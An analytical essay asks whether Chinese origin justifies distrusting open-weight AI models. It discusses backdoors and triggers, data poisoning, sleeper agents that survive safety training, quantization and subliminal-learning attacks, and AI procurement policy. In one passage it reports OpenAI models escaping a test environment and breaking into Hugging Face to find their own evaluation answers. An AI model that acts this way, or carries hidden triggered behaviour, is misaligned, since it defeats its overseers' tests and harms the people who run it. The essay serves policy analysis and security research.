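# Is a Developer's Country of Origin a Sound Basis for Distrusting Its Open-Weight AI Models?

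## The question and the argument for distrust

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese companies now release the most widely used of these models, and businesses in many countries, including the United States, have built products on them. Some American legislators and security analysts argue that Chinese origin is reason enough to distrust such a model, because Chinese law and the Chinese state could make its developer plant behaviour that users would not notice. Others reply that any developer, including an American one, could plant such behaviour, and that trust should depend on whether outsiders can check how a model was developed and how it behaves.

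The dispute already shapes policy. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Congress ordered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek removed from Pentagon systems, and that by September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

### What a user downloads

A language model is a very large calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights (also called parameters) through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until those probabilities fit the training text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t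 Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Most people use such models as a service. They type a prompt, which travels over the internet to the company's machines, and the answer comes back. The company can read the prompt and can change the model at any time. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that one request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words.

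Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own machines, so prompts do not go to the developer. The user can also train the model further on private data and keep using it after the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Sharma argues that a weight file is unlike a switch made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment manufacturer, because the vendor gives up control of the model once it releases the weights.

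None of this makes the model readable. Programmers can read published source code line by line, and any instruction to behave differently on a certain date is somewhere in the text, however well its author has disguised it. A weight file is a long list of numbers, and a rule that the model has learned may depend on a great many of them at once. It is more like a compiled program without its source code, but harder to read, since tools exist that turn a compiled program back into instructions.

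The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) uses "open" for models ranging from fully open-source, where the developer releases the code, training data and weights, to open-weight, where the developer usually withholds the data and code. If the training data is available, outsiders can at least search it for the source of a model's odd behavior.

### Hidden behaviour, backdoors and triggers

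Hidden behaviour is behaviour built into a model, intentionally or not and by anyone, that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted deliberately. A particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it.

In *Gaperon*, a French research team (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of French-English models of up to 24 billion parameters and added what they call harmless poison to the training text, to give other researchers something realistic to practise on. When given a sequence of three Latin words, the model switches from English to French or German. Otherwise it continues in English, so a user who never typed those words would have no reason to suspect anything. The team disclosed the trigger and published the training data along with the weights.

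A clean model responds to an input *x* with *f*(*x*), and a model with a backdoor whose trigger is *t* responds with *g*(*x*). The two responses are about the same for nearly every *x* that does not contain *t*, but when *x* contains *t*, *g*(*x*) is whatever the person who planted the backdoor chose. A test that never includes *t* therefore gives nearly the same result for both models, however many questions it contains.

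Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, though researchers have better methods than blind guessing. Planting a backdoor can be much easier. Fedasiuk cites research by the American developer Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. Because so few documents are needed, someone other than the developer could be responsible. Godey and colleagues regard every model trained on web text as potentially vulnerable.

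### How widely companies use Chinese models

The figure that American politicians quote most comes from the spring review by Hugging Face (2026), the American company that runs the main public repository of models. The review attributed 41 percent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models, the largest share of any country. Hugging Face published it in March, so the figure was eight months old when two congressional committees used it in November.

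In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. By their count, downloads of Chinese models overtook downloads of American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Chinese models were also the base for 70 percent of the new fine-tunes (models made by training an existing one further) and other adaptations that appeared on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Nearly all of these were built on Alibaba's Qwen family, which accounted for 69 percent of all new adaptations that month.

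These numbers are less reliable than they look. Lambert and Brand count a model as Chinese if the organisation that released it is headquartered in China, which they describe as an imperfect proxy. A "download" is any request for the model file, so automated software tests inflate the count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one.

Later counts are larger and harder to reconcile, though they don't change the ranking. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, whereas Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million downloads for Qwen in its whole history up to March. Part of the gap may exist because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other kinds of model. Alibaba told Fortune that developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of its models, but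 Constellation Research quotes a summer figure of 151,448 from Hugging Face.

Usage data support this. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months.

Several well-known American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It could replace most of them almost immediately,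 but one that is embedded in a larger system might take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

### The committees' case and a critic's

Those company details come from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page joint report published on 20 November 2026 by two US House committees, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees had written to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and extended the inquiry to DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with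 federal agencies and academics. They drew on published research and a September advisory from three American security agencies as well.

The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, conclude that Chinese open-weight models are repeating the history of Huawei's network equipment. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in the influence of the people who trained it, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." They want Chinese models kept out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a record that would show buyers which models a product uses.

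Four of the committees' five findings concern how widely American firms use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers obtained their capabilities and what Beijing hopes to gain from the dependence. Only the fifth concerns the models' behavior, which the committees say can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor are examples of adoption, not of harm. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages, reports no allegation there that any of the three companies broke a law. A classified annex contains further material that the public cannot assess.

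Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, writes that Chinese developers are subject to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." He adds that models are too large to inspect for anomalies, that one with a backdoor can pass the leading safety tests, and that companies building on Chinese base models without independent verification inherit whatever is in them. He nonetheless opposes an outright ban as unenforceable, and he describes the difficulty of auditing models as a problem that "is not about China, but about AI as a technology."

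*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) states the opposing view clearly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their own evaluation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercially hosted models, but safety filters blocked the malicious code they needed to submit. They then successfully used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Sherman concludes that policymakers should look at particular uses and test results rather than sort models into good and bad by country of origin.

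Sherman accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors and that some Chinese components may deserve restriction. His example shows what can be lost through a blanket exclusion, but it doesn't establish whether GLM 5.2 contains anything hidden. A model can be excellent at analysing an intrusion and still have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, concludes more broadly from the same incident that the new risks "do not map neatly" onto a division between American and Chinese models.

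### The argument in four premises

Neither the chairmen nor Fedasiuk set out their reasoning as a formal argument, and Fedasiuk might well reject so general a conclusion. But the case for treating origin as sufficient grounds can be reconstructed from what they and others in the debate assert:

1. The user can identify the model as Chinese.
2. A state hostile to the user can compel the model's developer.
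3. That state would want to use released weights against the people who run them, and the developer's own interests would not prevent it.
4. The user cannot check the model directly.

Therefore, the model's Chinese origin justifies distrusting it.

The first premise is less trivial than it sounds, because a product such as Composer 2 can be American but built on a Chinese base model. The argument needs both the second premise, which concerns power, and the third, which concerns will, because a state may have the legal means to do something it does not want to do. The third premise can fail in two ways. Beijing might see little use in sabotaging files that it cannot recall or update, or a developer with customers to lose might find ways to resist.

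The fourth premise explains why nationality matters to the argument. Origin is a proxy, an easily observed trait that stands in for a hidden one. If users could open a weight file and see whether it held a backdoor, they would not need to ask where it came from.

The conclusion is also more modest than the rhetoric around it. The claim is only that users have reason to act as though a Chinese model might have a backdoor, not that any existing one does. It leaves open how much distrust is warranted. Responses could range from extra testing before deployment to exclusion from every federal contract.

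The most direct objection is that premises 2 to 4 are also true of American developers. The United States has laws and agencies that can put pressure on companies, and intelligence services that might find a use for a model running inside foreign networks. The weights that American companies publish are also no easier to read than Chinese ones. If the argument is sound, a user outside the United States could replace "Chinese" with "American" and conclude that both countries' models deserve distrust. Several writers recommend policies consistent with this objection. Sharma recommends inspecting both open and closed models, and Just Security published a proposal to require every model, whatever its origin, to pass safety tests for market access.

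The strength of the reply depends on the user, because premise 2 concerns a state hostile to *the user*. An American federal agency can answer that its own government is not its adversary, so the symmetry does not hold for that agency. A ministry in Southeast Asia cannot give this answer. Sharma reports that the region's flagship models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases to hedge against dependence on either country. To persuade such users, a defender of the argument would have to show that Chinese developers are easier to compel than American ones, or that Beijing is more likely than Washington to use that power.

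## Four risks that distrust can mean

People who distrust Chinese models have different concerns. Some worry that their prompts will end up in China. Others object that a chatbot avoids the subject of Taiwan or gives out dangerous instructions too readily, and some fear a planted backdoor. The argument from state power and hostile intent is mainly about the backdoor, but legislators often support it with evidence about the other three.

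### Data, slant, weakness and sabotage

Data exposure means that prompts, uploaded files or account details reach the developer, or a government that can obtain them from the developer. This requires a connection to machines that the developer controls, so investigators can look for it in network traffic and privacy policies. Testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2025) cited DeepSeek's policy, under which the company stores users' text and audio on servers in China. The security firm Feroot also found login code in DeepSeek's web version that was linked to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company. Two university researchers confirmed the finding, according to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*.

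Origin matters for a service like this because it affects where the servers are and which officials can demand the data on them. Self-hosting removes this risk as far as the developer is concerned. A company that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud provider exposes its prompts to that provider, so it should ask about the provider's security and the American government's powers.

Political slant means that a model's answers withhold or distort information in ways that suit a government or the developer's own politics. Censorship is the most obvious form. Self-hosting removes any filter the company runs on its own service, but not a slant trained into the weights, although further training may reduce it. Origin is directly relevant because Chinese developers that serve the public at home must follow the state's content rules. Testers can put the same questions to several models, in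 several languages, and compare the answers. Refusals are easy to spot, but omissions from a summary are harder to notice.

Weak safeguards and poor quality can be unintentional. Users may be able to talk a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking), or the model may write code with security holes. Self-hosting can increase the risk, because a commercial service may block some harmful requests before they reach the model, while a company's own server has no such filter until someone installs one. A buyer would learn more about these faults by testing a model than by knowing where its developer is based. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025), but that evaluation did not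 cover the new model DeepSeek released in April 2026.

Deliberate sabotage means training or altering a model so that it harms the people who run it, usually in circumstances they are unlikely to test. A backdoor is in the weights, so self-hosting does not remove it, but does make it harder to use. A saboteur who cannot reach the server has to get the trigger into the model's input indirectly, perhaps through a web page, or choose a trigger that will turn up by itself, such as a date or the name of an agency. Origin matters if a hostile state can compel the developer to sabotage a model and would want to. The evidence would have to be something like a trigger that other people can reproduce, records of poisoned training data or an insider's testimony.

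| Risk | Does self-hosting remove it? | Does origin bear on it? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Yes, as regards the developer | Yes, for services the developer runs | Network traffic, privacy policies, server locations |
| Political slant and censorship | Only the filters on the developer's service | Yes, through state content rules | The same questions put to several models |
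| Weak safeguards or poor quality | No, and it may remove some protection | Weakly | Ordinary tests of the version in use |
| Deliberate sabotage | No, but it makes a backdoor harder to activate | Only if a state has both the power and the motive | A reproducible trigger, training records, insider testimony |

Some cases fall under more than one heading. If someone trained a self-hosted coding assistant with internet access to send passwords to an outside server, the result would be a data leak caused by sabotage, and self-hosting would not prevent it. Insecure code is harder to classify, because one vulnerable program looks much the same whether the model's developer was careless or malicious. Vulnerabilities that appeared only when a prompt named a particular customer would suggest intent but not prove it, since training can also produce strange associations by accident.

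### The DHS order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The order is dated 24 July, although *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

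Suppose a contractor downloads DeepSeek's weights, fine-tunes them on an agency's documents and runs the result in the agency's own data centre, with no outside connection. The order's wording seems to cover this product, but most of Mullin's reasons do not apply to it.

Mullin writes that DeepSeek is a Chinese company with servers in China, and that Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence arms "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. The contractor's product uses none of DeepSeek's infrastructure. Mullin also warns that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts and may track them afterwards, but the agency's staff would not need accounts. Their prompts could give China "actionable intelligence" only if they left the building. The critical vulnerabilities that security researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app would not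 affect the staff either. Mullin's advice for the period before removal is also largely about data: agencies should monitor traffic in and out, improve their logging and tighten controls on data leaving their systems.

One sentence does apply to the contractor's product: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Mullin's meaning is unclear. Malware is ordinarily code that a computer runs, but weights are numbers. Some older file formats for weights can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file, and developers often publish small programs with a model, but security staff can scan or read both. If Mullin means a backdoor in the weights, the sentence is about sabotage. "Other security vulnerabilities" could equally mean weak safeguards.

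The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports that the only research cited for the malware sentence is a study of the iPhone app. Bot Mutiny also lists, among the footnotes, an analysis of that app by the security company NowSecure. According to The Stochastic Parrot, DHS cites neither of the two evaluations of DeepSeek's models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency. So no published evidence about the models supports the one stated reason that applies to a self-hosted derivative.

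The Stochastic Parrot also found that the six-page order never uses the word "weights" and that DHS does not define "implementations". If an implementation is a running DeepSeek service, the rule covers products that pass prompts on to DeepSeek, and the stated reasons support it well. But the rule covers much more than those reasons support if the term includes every model built from DeepSeek's weights. A cautious agency lawyer would probably assume the broader meaning.

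DHS could defend that breadth without claiming to have found a backdoor. A purchasing officer cannot easily tell whether a vendor runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers or forwards prompts to China, and the vendor could switch later. Excluding everything connected with the supplier is simpler. DHS also reviewed a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and "affiliated evidence", which may contain more about the weights than the public summary.

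The exceptions process could, in principle, correct for the breadth. An agency can apply in writing with a "compelling justification" and propose other ways to reduce the risk, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides. Self-hosting would be an obvious thing to propose. But agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to apply, and by The Stochastic Parrot's count that window closed on 22 September, almost a month before the public heard about the order. (Johnson understands the rule differently, as 60 days' advance notice.)

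These are respectable reasons for caution in government purchasing. They don't make it any more likely that DeepSeek's weights contain something harmful.

The order is also weaker support for a general rule about Chinese models than it might appear. As Johnson points out, DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, so it does not cover Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. Johnson adds that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and mass data collection could apply to American models too. An earlier order under the same Act excluded Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland, from purchases by the intelligence agencies, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

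Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. But where such an order applies, federal contractors may not use an excluded supplier's products to carry out a contract, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

### Earlier restrictions on DeepSeek

The first American restrictions came in early 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model and its popular phone app, and mostly concerned the app. On 31 January, NASA barred staff from using DeepSeek's products with agency data or on agency devices and networks, as Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) recounts. The House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told staff not to install DeepSeek because attackers were "already exploiting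 DeepSeek to deliver malicious software". That warning was about outsiders exploiting the product, not about the developer planting anything in it. Commerce Department staff were told to avoid "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

State governments gave more varied reasons. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order cited the Chinese government's possible access to user data, unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. A self-hosted copy would send nothing to DeepSeek, but it would be just as easy to jailbreak. The Kansas testimony made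 similar points about data and jailbreaking and added that DeepSeek could spread propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party.

Texas and New York also acted through their executive branches. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that legislators in Georgia and Kansas instead introduced bills to keep DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" off state-issued devices. Those bills apply to a whole country's models rather than one company's, although much of the evidence then available concerned DeepSeek's app.

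Congress has used narrower language. Section 6604 of the defence law passed in December 2025 bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from the intelligence community's national security systems, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A Senate bill covering executive agencies uses much the same definition and ties it to High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The wording resembles what Congress used in 2022 to remove TikTok from federal devices. It suits a product that a company operates and can change daily, but it fits a file of weights on an agency's own server poorly. The Pentagon restriction that Sharma describes is broader because it covers DeepSeek's models.

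Governments outside the United States have also worried mostly about data. Yonhap reports that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and possible leaks. The same month, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, ordered all DeepSeek "products, applications and services" off government systems after the intelligence agencies judged the risk unacceptable, according to The Japan Times (2025). That wording is broad enough to cover downloaded weights, but CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the restrictions in Australia, South Korea, Italy and Taiwan to concerns about how the app manages data.

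In August 2025, American senators asked about sabotage directly. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, they recalled the removal of Huawei equipment and requested an evaluation of "any potential backdoors or vulnerabilities posed by Chinese open-source models" (Office of Senator Young, *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model*, 2025). But the first two items on their list are about applications sending data to servers in China and models passing Americans' data to the Chinese military. The Huawei comparison may explain why the letter mixes sabotage with data leaks. In network equipment, a backdoor is usually a concealed way for an outsider to get in or for data to get out. A backdoor in a model's weights gives nobody access unless the model can already send messages or run commands.

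The many government restrictions on DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence that its weights contain a backdoor. Most of these governments were responding to a real data risk, which self-hosting removes. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, as Airbnb does, can also test it for slant and weak safeguards, as it would test an American one. Such tests may miss sabotage or other hidden behaviour in the weights. The question is whether Chinese origin makes such behaviour likely enough to justify distrust.

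## What makes a model Chinese

The argument for distrust depends on users being able to tell that a model is Chinese. Anyone who downloads Qwen from Alibaba's page can tell, but a law firm that buys an assistant from an American vendor may not be able to.

### Criteria that disagree

A developer's country of incorporation is easy to look up but is a poor guide to whether its models are Chinese. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Headquarters are more informative, but they can move, as when the start-up behind the AI agent Manus relocated from China to Singapore in 2025. Going by the location of staff would make some of Microsoft's work Chinese, because the company has a research laboratory in Beijing. The location of the computers used for training is also a poor guide. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were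 training models in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips, but nobody would call a Qwen model Malaysian if it had been trained in Malaysia.

For an argument about state power, it makes sense to define a model's country of origin as the state whose law and officials can direct the organisation that trained it. Officials can question engineers, search offices and put pressure on owners, and registering in the Cayman Islands does little to protect a company whose staff live in Hangzhou. This definition does not give a single country when organisations in two countries train the same weights one after the other, which is now common.

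Cursor's Composer 2 is the best-known case. Cursor launched it as its own new model, but a developer called Fynn then found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. On 20 March 2026, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

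Harvey, a legal software company that counts OpenAI among its investors, was more open. It named Kimi K3 as the base when it announced Tenet, its first in-house model, in August 2026. Thomson Reuters fell in between. In the press release launching its model Thomson on 24 August, Thomson Reuters (2026) mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation" and described the model as fully owned and controlled by the company. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Business Insider that the foundation was Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives the exact versions.

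Some Chinese developers also build on American models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model.

| Model | Company based in | Base model | Who first named the base publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | United States | Kimi K2.5 (China) | An outside developer, March 2026 |
| Tenet | United States | Kimi K3 (China) | Harvey, at launch, August 2026 |
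| Thomson | Canada | Qwen3.5 (China) | The company's technology chief and technical report, August 2026 |
| R1 1776 | United States | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Perplexity, at launch, February 2025 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | China | Llama 3.3 (United States) | DeepSeek, at launch, January 2025 |

Perplexity, an American search company, made R1 1776 to remove the Chinese government's censorship from DeepSeek-R1, so it had a reason to advertise which model it started from.

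### How laws and bills draw the line

Most American definitions are based on the company. The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a bill that Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced in 2025, counts a foreign person as a "foreign adversary entity" if it has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country, or is organised under that country's laws. The definition also covers any entity in which such persons hold "at least a 20 percent stake" and anyone under their "direction or control".

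This definition handles the Cayman problem well, since a company need meet only one of the conditions. It works less well for tracing where a model's weights came from. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, does not become a foreign adversary entity by building on a Moonshot model, and the bill has no rule for derived models. But an American start-up that trained a model from scratch in Ohio would count as a foreign adversary entity if a Chinese investor held a fifth of its shares. The list of banned AI is to contain whatever "a foreign adversary" produced or developed, but the bill defines that term as a country, so a literal reading might leave out models from private Chinese companies.

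Congress chose a narrower rule for the Pentagon, set out in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. It requires the removal of any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The same applies to AI from High Flyer and the entities it owns, funds or supports. For other companies domiciled in China, the secretary of defence need only consider issuing guidance. The mandatory part covers DeepSeek's Llama derivative, even though its base model is American. It is less clear whether it covers R1 1776, because Perplexity did the last round of development and the section doesn't define "successor".

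The DHS order against DeepSeek, read broadly, covers R1 1776. So the same weights could be excluded from a civilian agency's network and arguably permitted on a Pentagon one.

The law firm Freshfields concludes that section 1532 requires contractors to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. Cursor's launch shows why a contractor might have trouble doing so. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee describe a similar problem with models that companies have "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

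### South Korea's argument about foreign parts

South Korea has tried a definition based on the weights themselves. Its government required a few teams building national models, whose computing power and data it pays for, to develop their models domestically from design through pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Derivatives of foreign systems were ineligible, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*.

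In January 2026 critics pointed out that a model from Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, used a vision encoder from Qwen. AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* identifies the model as HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that the language model can process. Naver had not concealed the component's foreign origin, which few people had noticed even though the company described the component in its technical report.

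The science ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January. In the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said that using outside encoders was common, but that Naver had used the weights "in a frozen state", without training them further. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry said the evaluation had already finished. It plans to award marks according to how much of the training a team did itself.

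Thomson would fail the ministry's basic requirement that a team initialise the weights and train them itself. Yet Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* presents Thomson as a route to "sovereign" AI. The two uses of "sovereign" reflect different aims. South Korea wanted to build domestic skill in training models, while Thomson Reuters wanted a model that no supplier could withdraw or reprice.

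Both aims differ somewhat from security. A frozen encoder would preserve anything Alibaba had put in it, but it outputs only numbers describing an image, and these could cause harm only if the Korean language model reacted to them. An encoder that Naver had trained further might have satisfied the ministry while still containing most of what was there before.

### What each kind of derivative inherits

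Fine-tuning starts with all of the base model's weights and adjusts them to improve the model's responses to the examples in the new data. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in those examples, the training doesn't target the backdoor. The backdoor may weaken by accident as other weights change, or it may survive intact. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), deliberately planted backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training.

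The simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of their parameters. If both are fine-tunes of the same base *θ₀*, with changes *Δ₁* and *Δ₂*, an equal merge is *θ₀* + ½*Δ₁* + ½*Δ₂*. This halves the changes from each fine-tune but keeps the base in full. Merging two American fine-tunes of Qwen therefore does not dilute Qwen, though it may weaken a backdoor that only one of the fine-tuners planted.

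A compressed copy of a model stores the weights with fewer digits, or omits some weights, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. It usually behaves much like the original, with small losses. But Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves after a user rounds the weights with a standard method. So even if the original passes its tests, the compressed copy that a company runs may still misbehave.

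In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from text written by another model (the teacher) and receives none of its weights. The student picks up the facts, style and ways of reasoning in that text, along with any slant. It can easily miss behaviour that the teacher shows only in response to a trigger, if nobody typed that trigger while collecting the data. It may also fail to learn the teacher's refusals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning in April that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails.

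### American behaviour in Chinese models

That warning concerned Chinese companies copying American models. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies called this "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to CyberInsider, which also notes that distillation is itself a legitimate technique. The objection is to taking outputs on this scale without permission.

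If the agencies are right, some of Qwen's and Kimi's capabilities come from American models. The House committees warn about the influence of a model's developers, but they also find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If both are true, a Chinese model such as Qwen would carry some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's influence as well as Alibaba's. This doesn't make a backdoor less likely, since a developer could copy Claude's programming skill and still add a backdoor.

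American companies also train models on the outputs of Chinese models. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models (2025) on Meta's Llama and trained them partly on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. A buyer who checked only the developer and the base model would find no link to China.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) suggests that a company cannot rely on reading the training text and removing anything objectionable. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only responses that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly malicious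 after being trained on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from normal models.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let the student have weights *θ₀* and the teacher *θ₀* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small change that includes the love of owls. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the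 student's weights by *ηJᵀJδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

*δ* · *ηJᵀJδ* = *η*|*Jδ*|² ≥ 0.

The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, on any input, even lists of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, *δ* would no longer describe the gap between the two models, and the guarantee would not hold.

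So hidden traits of Claude are unlikely to reach Kimi this way, because Moonshot did not start from Claude's weights. The worrying case is a Qwen-based model generating training data for another Qwen-based model, which is plausible because so many companies build on Qwen.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different biases would have made different choices, and found that merely rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack that worked between different models and survived a full paraphrase of the training data. The attack could also plant behaviour that a password activated. A different base model therefore protects well against accidental transfer, but less well against someone who prepares the data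 on purpose.

### Testing lineage without the maker's help

Fynn's discovery about Cursor depended on an identifier that a more careful company would have removed. Other methods compare the models themselves, and a flawed comparison can do serious damage.

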